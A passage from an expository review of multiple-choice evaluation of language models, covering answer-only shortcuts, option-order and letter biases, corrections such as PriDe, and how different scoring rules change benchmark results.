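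In another test, a model saw one option at a time, without the question, and labelled it true or false. If it labelled m options true and the correct one was among them, it scored 1/m, as if it had guessed among them. It scored 0 if it labelled only wrong options true, and 1/4 if it labelled none true. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so comparing the options must have helped. On HellaSwag, however, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

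Finally, the models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. For Llama 2 on ARC, the researchers read 50 cases where the model chose the correct option and 50 where it didn't. In 43 of the successes, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. In the failures, none of the invented questions did. Reconstructing the question could therefore explain some of the successes, but in more than half of them the invented question had a different meaning.

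### What a trained classifier can separate

Prompting a model with only the answer options shows how well it can pick the correct one without being trained for the task. Chandak and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B on sets of options with the correct one marked, without the questions, and then tested it on sets it hadn't seen. If a benchmark had no training questions, they trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half.

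| Benchmark | Chance level | Trained on options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column applies the correction for guessing from the previous section, which makes tests with different numbers of options comparable.

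Several of these benchmarks are revisions meant to improve on the originals. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag intended to remove such cues. Given only the options, untrained models score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, originally had four options per question, and picking the odd one out worked well. A revision made in response has only one wrong option per question, and the classifier still reached 83% on it.

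MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to those in MMLU. This lowered the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the classifier's score rose slightly. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell apart from correct ones. They found the same pattern in an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model, where the classifier reached 61%.

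These numbers reflect the benchmarks more than any model tested on them. The classifier was trained on many labelled examples and could learn what correct options look like in one particular benchmark, while a model being tested normally gets no such training. Without this training, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so 18 of the classifier's 31 points above chance came from the training. A better classifier might find more differences between correct and incorrect options, so each figure is a minimum for how separable they are.

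A high score doesn't prove that the differences are superficial either. Qwen3-4B has some knowledge of the world, and on TruthfulQA v2 it might be picking whichever of the two statements is true. But Chandak and colleagues got similar results on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag with DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters. That suggests that much of the separation between right and wrong answers takes little knowledge, at least on those three benchmarks. DeBERTa couldn't learn the task on the two benchmarks with ten options, so this evidence doesn't extend to them.

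### What models write when the question is missing

When models reason in writing, researchers can also read how they arrived at a choice. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All 12 models scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

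Writing out reasoning significantly raised scores in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. When answering without reasoning, a few models, including GPT-5 Mini, scored about as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it, so their ordinary scores could come largely from the options. Reasoning noticeably widened the gap between scores with and without the question.

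The researchers then read 180 choices-only answers to ARC questions, half of them correct, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. On ARC, shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, but Balepur and colleagues found no such link on MMLU.

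When a model given only the answer options guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of incorrect answers. These percentages exclude answers in which the model did not guess a question.

The gap between 83% and 9% can't show whether the models worked out the question before choosing an option. A model that chose an option some other way and then wrote a question to suit it would also produce such a gap, because a question written for the correct option is more likely to resemble the original than one written for a wrong option.

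The models' written reasoning seems somewhat related to their choices. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify the option a model had picked from the reasoning alone. When the researchers added an oddity to the options, such as a duplicate of the correct answer, the models either mentioned it or changed their choice. Neither check proves that the reasoning caused the answer.

Changing a question's options gives more direct evidence about whether a model uses a cue in them. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle instead. This change followed an exam-writing rule against options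 that stand out from the rest.

### Whether models use the cues when they can see the question

None of these experiments shows that a model ignores a question it can read. A student who can guess an answer from the options may still read the question first. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) provides the main evidence that models do something similar.

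Researchers built a contrast set, a test made of matched pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different correct answers. In their example, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is the correct answer to one of the questions. A model that uses only the options has no basis for answering the two questions differently. If it picks "the sun" both times, it gets exactly one right, so cues in the options can't raise its accuracy above 50%.

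Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and Balepur and Rudinger were wary of biases in questions written by models. They instead looked for pairs among 7,611 existing questions from six tests of common sense and school science. Two questions could form a pair if the correct answer to each had nearly the same meaning as a wrong option of the other, so a question writer had considered the remaining wrong option plausible. An algorithm then selected as many pairs as possible without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared a sample of these pairs with randomly formed ones, and all three found the wrong options in the selected pairs more plausible.

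Twelve models from 2023 and 2024 took both the original test and the contrast set, with the questions shown. If one of them had owed its place in the ranking to cues in the options, it should have dropped on the contrast set. None dropped markedly. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/(all pairs)

Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings of the twelve models was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Only about four of the 66 pairs of models therefore changed order with five examples, and about three with ten. Yet the same models often beat chance when shown only the options, and models with higher ordinary scores tended to beat it by more. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models did not rely on these shortcuts when they could see the question.

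This is good evidence that cues didn't determine the ranking, but weaker evidence that they didn't raise the scores, because the order would have been the same if cues had added ten points to every model's score on the original test. The scores are hard to compare because the original questions had two to eight options and the contrast set always has two. A more direct check would be to count the pairs in which a model gets both questions right, since a model that always picks the same option can't do this.

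The models tested are also old by now. Newer ones can extract more from the options, and reasoning models spend much of their answer comparing the options. So although the contrast set shows that being able to answer without the question doesn't imply ignoring it, the result doesn't establish how today's models behave.

### Removing the questions that leak

The obvious fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes to test candidates for its appeal courts.

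Claude Haiku 4.5 received each question's answer options eight times, in random orders and without the question. It chose correctly 38.3% of the time, and its correct answers were concentrated in a minority of questions. It chose the correct option all eight times for 1,419 questions, compared with an expected 0.2 from random guessing. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

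On the filtered items, Haiku scored 20.4% when shown only the answer options. That is below chance because the filter had kept the questions on which Haiku preferred a wrong option. But GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%.

A raw score like this can mislead, because many models favour a particular letter (the subject of the next section). Ovcharov therefore worked out what each model's habit alone would earn:

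habit score = sum over the letters of (share of the model's picks × share of correct answers at that letter)

Llama 3.1 8B's score of 29.2% is little evidence of a leak. It answered "A" 92% of the time, and "A" was correct for 29% of the questions, so its letter preferences alone would earn 28.7%. Of the 18 models that hadn't taken part in the filtering, four scored well above what their letter preferences would earn: GPT-5.6 by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. None of the others did so by more than 3.1 points.

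Simple surface cues can't explain this. In the full set, always choosing the longest option scored 27.8%, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the exact words of each option scored 12.8%. Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one says "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the real phrase without seeing the question. Ovcharov argues that such a test measures whether a model recognises plausible law, although it is presented as a test of legal reasoning. This recognition still requires legal knowledge, so the 51.5% isn't a measure of cheating.

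Memory is another possible explanation, since the questions have been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, a task where knowledge of the law wouldn't help. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the test. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone. The study had no equally strong model trained before the questions were published, so it couldn't rule memory out completely.

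Rewriting the options didn't remove the clues either. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so every option was real law. Sonnet's choices-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance means the options still carry information, because a test-taker could improve their odds by avoiding whichever option looks best.

In contrast, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the question on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams. Its four-option questions list several statements in the question and offer options such as "i and iii", which have no content to recognise when the question is removed. A test could copy this layout, although a comparison of two exams is weak evidence for a general rule. The failed filter is also only one case, which used one filtering model, and Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different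 companies.

### Screening for shortcuts only

A filter based on choices-only accuracy removes questions that a model answered by inferring the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues designed BenchMarker to keep those questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A judge model compares the guesses with the original. BenchMarker flags a shortcut only if the majority verdict is that the models found the answer but not the question. The best judge agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 questions, compared with 64% for labelling every question as free of shortcuts.

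The distinction matters most for TruthfulQA. The models could answer 83% of its questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts after BenchMarker set aside the cases with a matching question. The rate was 12% for MMLU, 31% for HellaSwag and 34% for GoldenSwag, which was meant to improve on HellaSwag but again did no better.

These rates could be too high or too low. A lucky guess can also pair a correct answer with the wrong question, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so much of MMLU's 12% could be luck. But a model might also choose an answer by a surface cue and then write a matching question to justify it, which BenchMarker would count as harmless.

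Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the reported shortcuts affected ordinary scores. When they removed the questions with these shortcuts, the ranking of ten models across 12 benchmarks stayed the same. The models also didn't score consistently higher on these questions. They scored higher on them in SuperGPQA (53% against 47% on the rest) but much lower in TruthfulQA (60% against 78%). If models were using the shortcuts heavily, one would expect higher scores on these questions more often, unless the questions are also harder in other ways.

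### Comparing scores with and without the question

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test and 45% when it sees only the answer options. Balepur and Rudinger reject treating the 35-point difference as the model's real ability, because the model may have used the question even where it could have managed without it. The difference is better understood as a minimum, because even if the model got the same 45 questions in a hundred right on the full test, it got another 35 right only when it could read the question. How it answered the 45 is unknown, and some will be lucky guesses. Raman and colleagues' stricter comparison, which subtracts choices-only performance from their measure of option use, may therefore subtract too much.

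On a sample of 400 of Ovcharov's filtered questions, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question and 52.4% without it. At least 43 points of the higher score therefore depended on seeing the question. To find out whether the rest did too, an experimenter would have to change the question while keeping the options, as the contrast set does, and see whether the model's answer changes.

The minimum applies only to the model that took both tests. Ovcharov found that, among eleven models, those with higher ordinary scores also tended to score higher without the question, although GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 account for most of that pattern. A benchmark's makers can't assume that choices-only accuracy measured with current models will hold for later ones.

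Even if a model scores no better than chance when it sees only the answer options, multiple choice isn't necessarily equivalent to free generation. The options can still help once the model has the question, for instance by letting it check its own result against the list.

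## The order and labels of the options

Many models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are rearranged, which a model that went by what the options mean should not do. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in the MMLU test to the same letter. Llama 30B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%).

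Two biases could produce such results. A letter prior is a tendency to choose a particular label, such as "A", regardless of the text beside it. A position preference is a tendency to choose the option in a particular position, such as first, regardless of its label or text. In an ordinary test the two have the same effect, because A is always at the top and D at the bottom.

### Separating letters from positions

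Suppose two models answer the earlier baker question, with its options 84, 54, 114 and 44, without reading it. One always answers "A", and the other always picks the option on the top line.

| Version | Options from top to bottom | Always "A" picks | Always top line picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A) 84, B) 54, C) 114, D) 44 | 84 | 84 |
| Numbers reversed | A) 44, B) 114, C) 54, D) 84 | 44 | 44 |
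| Letters reversed | D) 84, C) 54, B) 114, A) 44 | 44 | 84 |
| Whole lines reversed | D) 44, C) 114, B) 54, A) 84 | 84 | 44 |

An ordinary reshuffle moves the numbers and leaves the letters where they are. Both models then switch from 84 to 44, and the experimenter can't tell them apart by reshuffling the numbers again, because A stays on the top line. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to move the letters as well.

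In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran these three reversals on six models and six benchmarks and counted how often the answer changed. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing whole lines changed more answers than reversing only the letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, for example, Gemini Pro changed 32.1% of its answers with the lines reversed and 19.0% with only the letters reversed. The three sizes of Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern.

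Zheng and colleagues concluded that the options' letters matter more than their positions. For each letter, they measured the share of questions the model got right when that letter marked the correct answer, then took the standard deviation of these shares. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. When they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, it was still 5.1. If the model had only been favouring certain positions, shuffling would have evened out its accuracy across letters. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced the standard deviation to 1.0.

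Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Results for other models were mixed. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still clearly favoured certain positions, and for two sizes of Llama 2 the imbalance grew slightly on MMLU and ARC.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, while Zheng and colleagues measured whether a model does better at some letters than at others. A model could change many answers when the lines are reversed and still favour no position overall, if it moved towards the top as often as towards the bottom. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tried to separate the effect of labels from that of position by replacing the letters with rare symbols and shuffling the symbols. The imbalance changed unpredictably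 from model to model, and they could not say how much of it came from each cause.

### Estimating and removing the letter prior

For correcting a score, it may not matter which habit is responsible. Zheng and colleagues model the probability that a model gives to a letter as

P(letter) = prior(letter) × preference(option at that letter) / Z

where Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The preference depends only on the option's content. The prior covers everything that goes with the letter, including its usual place in the list.

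Suppose a model's prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 each for B, C and D. On one question, its content preference is 0.30 for the correct option and 0.35 for a wrong rival, with the remaining 0.35 shared by the other two. If the correct option is at A and the rival at D, their products are

correct: 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, rival: 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07

and the model answers correctly. If the two swap places, they become

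correct: 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, rival: 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

and the model gets the question wrong. Its view of the two options has not changed at all.

An experimenter sees only the products, but PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, recovers the prior from them. It starts with a small sample of the test, such as 5% of the questions. The model answers each sampled question once for every rotation of its options. With four options, it answers four times, and each option appears beside each letter exactly once.

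For each sampled question, PriDe multiplies the four probabilities that A received, does the same for the other letters, and takes the fourth root of each product. For A, the product is

0.4⁴ × (the four content preferences multiplied together) / (the four values of Z multiplied together)

For B, C and D, the expression is the same but with 0.2⁴ in place of 0.4⁴. The content preferences and the Z values are identical for every letter, so they cancel when the roots are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which is the prior. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

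PriDe averages these estimates over the sample. The model then answers each remaining question once, with the options in their original order. PriDe divides each letter's probability by that letter's prior and chooses the letter with the highest result. With a 5% sample and four options, this takes an average of 1.15 runs per question, compared with four when the options are rotated on the whole test.

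In the example, when the rival is at A, the division gives 0.14/0.4 = 0.35 for the rival and 0.06/0.2 = 0.30 for the correct option. When the correct option is at A, it gives 0.07/0.2 = 0.35 for the rival and 0.12/0.4 = 0.30 for the correct option. The rival now scores higher in both orders. PriDe has made the model consistent, but it has also removed a correct answer that the model gave only because it favors the letter A. If the model had preferred the correct option, the same division would have corrected its answer when the rival was at A.

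The calculation relies on the model's content preferences and its prior both staying the same when the options are reordered. It also applies one average prior to the whole test, although a model might lean towards A on legal questions and towards C on sums. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's label preferences were moderately similar across subjects, and that a prior estimated on one subject area transferred well to another.

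### Gaps between the best and worst orders

An early study of option order reported much larger effects than a reshuffled test would normally show. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions and found gaps of about 13% to 75% between the highest and lowest scores that reordering could produce. The smallest and largest gaps came from the same set of logical deduction problems, on which GPT-4 ranged from 84.2% to 97.3% and InstructGPT from 24.6% to 98.7%.

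These ranges compare favourable orders with unfavourable ones, both chosen by someone who knows the answers. A question that a model gets right in one order and wrong in another counts as right in the higher score and wrong in the lower one, so the gap is the share of questions that reordering can turn from right to wrong. A model that always answers "A" would have a gap of 100 points, because the correct option can always be put at A or moved away from it. But on a long test with randomly ordered options, it would score about 25% after almost any reshuffle.

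Reshuffling the options can change many of a model's individual answers while leaving its mean accuracy unchanged. How much it changes the ranking of several models is a separate question.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that answers change when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and their positions determine which one it picks. In one such question, about what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, the options included "overpriced" and "expensive". InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, which suggests that the sensitivity depends partly on the question.

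### How often answers change and where they go

Many later studies summarise order effects with one number, such as how unevenly a model uses the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that this number combines two behaviours. They had 41 open models answer questions from 12 benchmarks, with the options in every rotation. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

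If a model sticks with one option through four rotations, its answers land once on each letter, so they can't make the overall use of letters uneven. Only questions with changing answers can. It follows exactly that

standard deviation of the letters' shares = flip rate × positional skew

where the skew is the same standard deviation, calculated for the flipping questions alone.

Suppose one model changes its answer on 40% of questions when the options are reordered, and on those questions it chooses A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. Another changes its answer on only 10% of questions, but on those it chooses A 85% of the time and each other letter 5%. Over the whole test, both models choose A 31% of the time and each other letter 23%, so the standard deviation of the four shares is about 0.035 for both. This score therefore doesn't distinguish a mild preference for A on many questions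 from a strong preference for A on a few.

Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options rotated into four different orders. It answered "A" every time, whether A was heat, electrical, solar or light. A test that used only the order with heat first would have credited the model with knowing the answer.

More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across combinations of model and benchmark. Part of this correlation is unavoidable. A model that flips on a question must get it wrong at least once, so a model with 90% accuracy over four rotations can flip on at most 40% of questions. But the correlation was still −0.88 for the four-option tests on which accuracy was too low to impose a limit.

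Ok and colleagues also found that flips were concentrated on questions where the two most probable letters had similar probabilities, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had suspected. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy. It followed the letter prior, which they estimated with PriDe on separate questions, and shrank when they divided that prior out.

### Changes in the ranking

Alzahrani and colleagues reshuffled the options on three MMLU subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts) for 11 open models. They first edited options such as "all of the above", which would make no sense in a new position. Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth. Based on the accuracies they report, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

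This is weaker evidence about leaderboards than it looks. The three subjects contain only about 300 questions, so one question changes a score by about a third of a point, and in two cases neighbouring models in the new ranking were one question apart. The subjects were also hard for these models, which scored between 24% and 45% after the reshuffle, compared with 25% for guessing. Models that are mostly unsure can be expected to change many answers. Still, Yi-6B lost 8.3 points, or about 25 questions.

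Alzahrani and colleagues also report that small changes to a test can shift a model's rank by up to eight places. Those changes include new label symbols and a different way of reading the model's choice (covered in the next section), as well as a new order of the options.

When Ok and colleagues compared all pairs of models on each benchmark, 15.4% of the pairs swapped ranks between one rotation and another. A model's score can't differ between two rotations by more than its flip rate, so two models with low flip rates can swap ranks only if their scores were already close.

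### Option order and newer models

For the strongest recent models, option order has had little effect on scores. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 past questions from the American law school admission test, first with the five options in their original order and then after one fixed reshuffle. No model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and even the two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, changed by less than a percentage point.

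Results on individual questions were less stable. The six larger models, which Ku calls frontier models, switched between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and the two small models did so on 25% to 30%. Among the larger models, GPT-5 switched on 5 questions and QwQ-32B on 64. QwQ lost 32 correct answers and gained 32, so its score stayed at 93.2%. These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the share of changed answers could be higher.

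Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance because gains and losses nearly balanced. But a model that favours certain letters would also show roughly equal gains and losses when the options are randomly reshuffled, because the correct option moves towards a favoured letter about as often as away from it. Two other results better support chance. Neither small model used some letters significantly more than others, and when they answered the same question five times with the options in the same order, all five answers agreed only 35% to 45% of the time.

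The most direct way to test for an effect of option order is to compare how often a model changes its answers when the options are reshuffled with how often it does so when they are repeated in the same order. Ok and colleagues did this for three closed OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, with one-letter replies. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna was clearly affected by order, with 16.8% and 21.0%, and most of those changes would have occurred without reshuffling. An experimenter who skips the repeat can easily mistake random variation for an effect of order.

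In video reasoning, stronger models show a smaller position bias, but it hasn't disappeared. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) covers a set-up in which one model answers a question about a long video eight times and a second model, the verifier, looks at frames from the video and picks an answer. On 500 five-option questions, the weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, chose A more often than A was correct, by 4.4 points when it saw 16 frames and by 8.0 when it saw 48. For the stronger verifiers, the two rates differed by at most 1.4 points. But verifiers at every level chose the last option less often than it was correct.

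The study didn't reshuffle the options, so some of that shortfall could come from questions whose correct answer was both last and hard to recognise. It also found that Phi-3.5-Vision had a significant preference for A only when it replied with a bare letter. When the model put its letter in the requested answer phrase, the preference was not significant on any benchmark. The form of each reply was up to the model, so this doesn't show that requiring the phrase would remove the bias.

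### What averaging over orders repairs

Testers can average a model's scores across several option orders or combine its answers. To average scores, they run the whole test in each order and take the mean accuracy. If each option appears under each letter equally often, neither the mean nor a ranking based on it depends on where the test's makers put the correct answers. The ranking still depends on which questions are in the test. Averaging scores does not make the model's individual answers more stable.

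Wei and colleagues propose asking each question twice, the second time with the options in reverse order. They multiply the two probabilities that each option receives and choose the option with the largest product. This cancels any preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, because an option near one end of the list moves to the other, but it doesn't cancel a preference for both ends over the middle.

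In the earlier example, the correct option is at A and the rival is at D, so the products are 0.12 × 0.06 = 0.0072 for the correct option and 0.07 × 0.14 = 0.0098 for the rival. Swapping the two gives the same result. But if the rival starts at B, it moves only to C, and its product is 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049. The correct option then has the larger product, so the answer still depends on the order. Using all four rotations would remove this dependence on the letter.

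Ok and colleagues compared these corrections on tests with at least three options:

| Method | Accuracy range across letters (points) | Pairs of models that change order | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order combined with its reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
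| PriDe, then order combined with its reverse | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The range is a model's accuracy when the correct option is always at the model's best letter, minus its accuracy when the correct option is always at the model's worst letter. A stable wrong answer is one that a model gives in every rotation.

PriDe and the reversal method reduce the range by similar amounts but in different ways. PriDe spreads the changing answers more evenly across the letters but hardly affects how many answers change, so the ranking of models remains as unstable as before. The reversal method, which combines an order with its reverse, removes about a third of these changes, and fewer pairs of models swap ranks.

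However, about two in five of the flips it resolves end in a wrong option, so greater stability doesn't necessarily mean greater knowledge. The 2.8-point gain in accuracy is for a procedure that queries the model twice, so someone who queries it once won't get that gain.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, argue that "consistent accuracy" may be a more reliable basis for ranking models than ordinary accuracy. A simple version of this stricter measure would give credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. On four-option questions, a model that always picks "A" would then score zero instead of 25%.

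In the worked example, the score depends on the rule because the model is right only when the correct option is at A. In any other position, the correct option's product is 0.06 and the rival's is at least 0.07. The model therefore gets a full point if the test puts the correct option at A, a quarter of a point if scores are averaged over the four rotations, and nothing under PriDe or the every-rotation rule. None of these methods would correct for wording that reveals the correct option, because the wording is the same in every order.

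## How scoring rules read an answer from the output

On the same MMLU questions, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with one evaluation program, 63.7% with another and 48.8% with a third. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that LLaMA's scores there were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the three programs on eight models.

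All three programs used prompts with four lettered options and five solved examples, worded slightly differently. They differed more in how they read the model's answer. The original program, from the Berkeley team behind MMLU, compares the probabilities of the four letters. Stanford's HELM has the model write its answer and checks whether it is the correct letter. The Harness, from the research lab EleutherAI, at that time compared the probabilities of complete answers, each a letter and the text beside it.

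| Model | Original: compares letters | HELM: model writes a letter | Old Harness: compares full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

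Falcon 40B ranks third with the original program and first with the Harness. The three weakest models, which barely beat chance when scored on answer letters, gain 7 to 10 points under the Harness, while the three largest LLaMA models lose 9 to 15. Hugging Face describes LLaMA 65B's loss of about 15 percentage points as a 30% difference because it measures the loss relative to the lower score. The old Harness may also have split text into tokens in a way that disadvantaged the LLaMA models, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole loss.

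Contributors to the Harness then changed its MMLU scoring to match the original program. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described problems that made MMLU scores from different sources hard to compare.

### One question under three rules

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. With letters added, the options are A) coffee cup, B) whirlpool bath, C) cup and D) puddle.

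Letter scoring shows the model the question and the lettered options, followed by "Answer:". The program looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and takes the highest:

choice = letter with the highest P(letter | question and options)

It ignores every other token, even one that the model was more likely to write.

Text scoring usually shows the model only the question. The program adds each option's text in turn and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, which gives P(answer | question). Every extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1, and this penalises long answers. Many programs therefore take the logarithm and divide it by the length:

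score = ln P(answer | question) / number of tokens in the answer

These scores are negative, and the option closest to zero wins.

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and an extraction rule searches it for a pattern, such as a letter after the words "the answer is".

Suppose a model assigns the following invented probabilities, with each word counted as one token:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Logarithm per token |
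|---|---|---|---|
| A) coffee cup | 0.08 | 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 | −3.45 |
| B) whirlpool bath | 0.10 | 0.0002 × 0.2 = 0.00004 | −5.06 |
| C) cup | 0.14 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| D) puddle | 0.03 | 0.02 | −3.91 |

Letter scoring selects C, the cup. Text scoring selects A, the coffee cup, but would select D, the puddle, if it didn't divide by length. The four letters have a combined probability of only 0.35, so the model will probably begin its reply with some other word. If it writes "Nobody fits in a cup or a puddle, so the answer is B", generated-answer scoring marks it correct. With different probabilities, one of the other rules could have been the only one to mark the model correct.

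### Probability divided among wordings

"Whirlpool bath" scores poorly under text scoring because the prompt doesn't list the options, so nothing in it makes that phrase likely. The model might give "bathtub" a probability of 0.30, but the program ignores it because "bathtub" isn't an option. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer share a fixed total of probability and the test counts only one of them. In another of their examples, which asks for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

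Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability of the same words after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", without the question:

ratio = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. Suppose the neutral prompt gives "coffee cup" a probability of 0.0005, "whirlpool bath" 0.000001, "cup" 0.004 and "puddle" 0.002. The ratios are then 2, 40, 2.5 and 10, so "whirlpool bath" scores highest by a wide margin.

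The choice between these versions of text scoring can matter a great deal. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got these scores without any solved examples:

| Test | Highest probability | Logarithm per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

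PMI did best or tied for best on most of the tests in the study. HellaSwag was an exception because many of its wrong endings are odd in themselves, and PMI divides out this clue that they are wrong.

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings explained the low scores of the other two rules. They used COPA, a test in which a model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, and reversed each item so that the two options came first and the model scored the same closing sentence after each. With only one wording to score, there is no competition, and all the rules necessarily agree. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason for the low scores. If so, the reversal should have raised the plain probability score, but it did so for only four of the eight models, and the largest model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The researchers suggest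 that the reversed items read less naturally, which would hide some of the benefit but also makes the experiment weaker evidence for their explanation.

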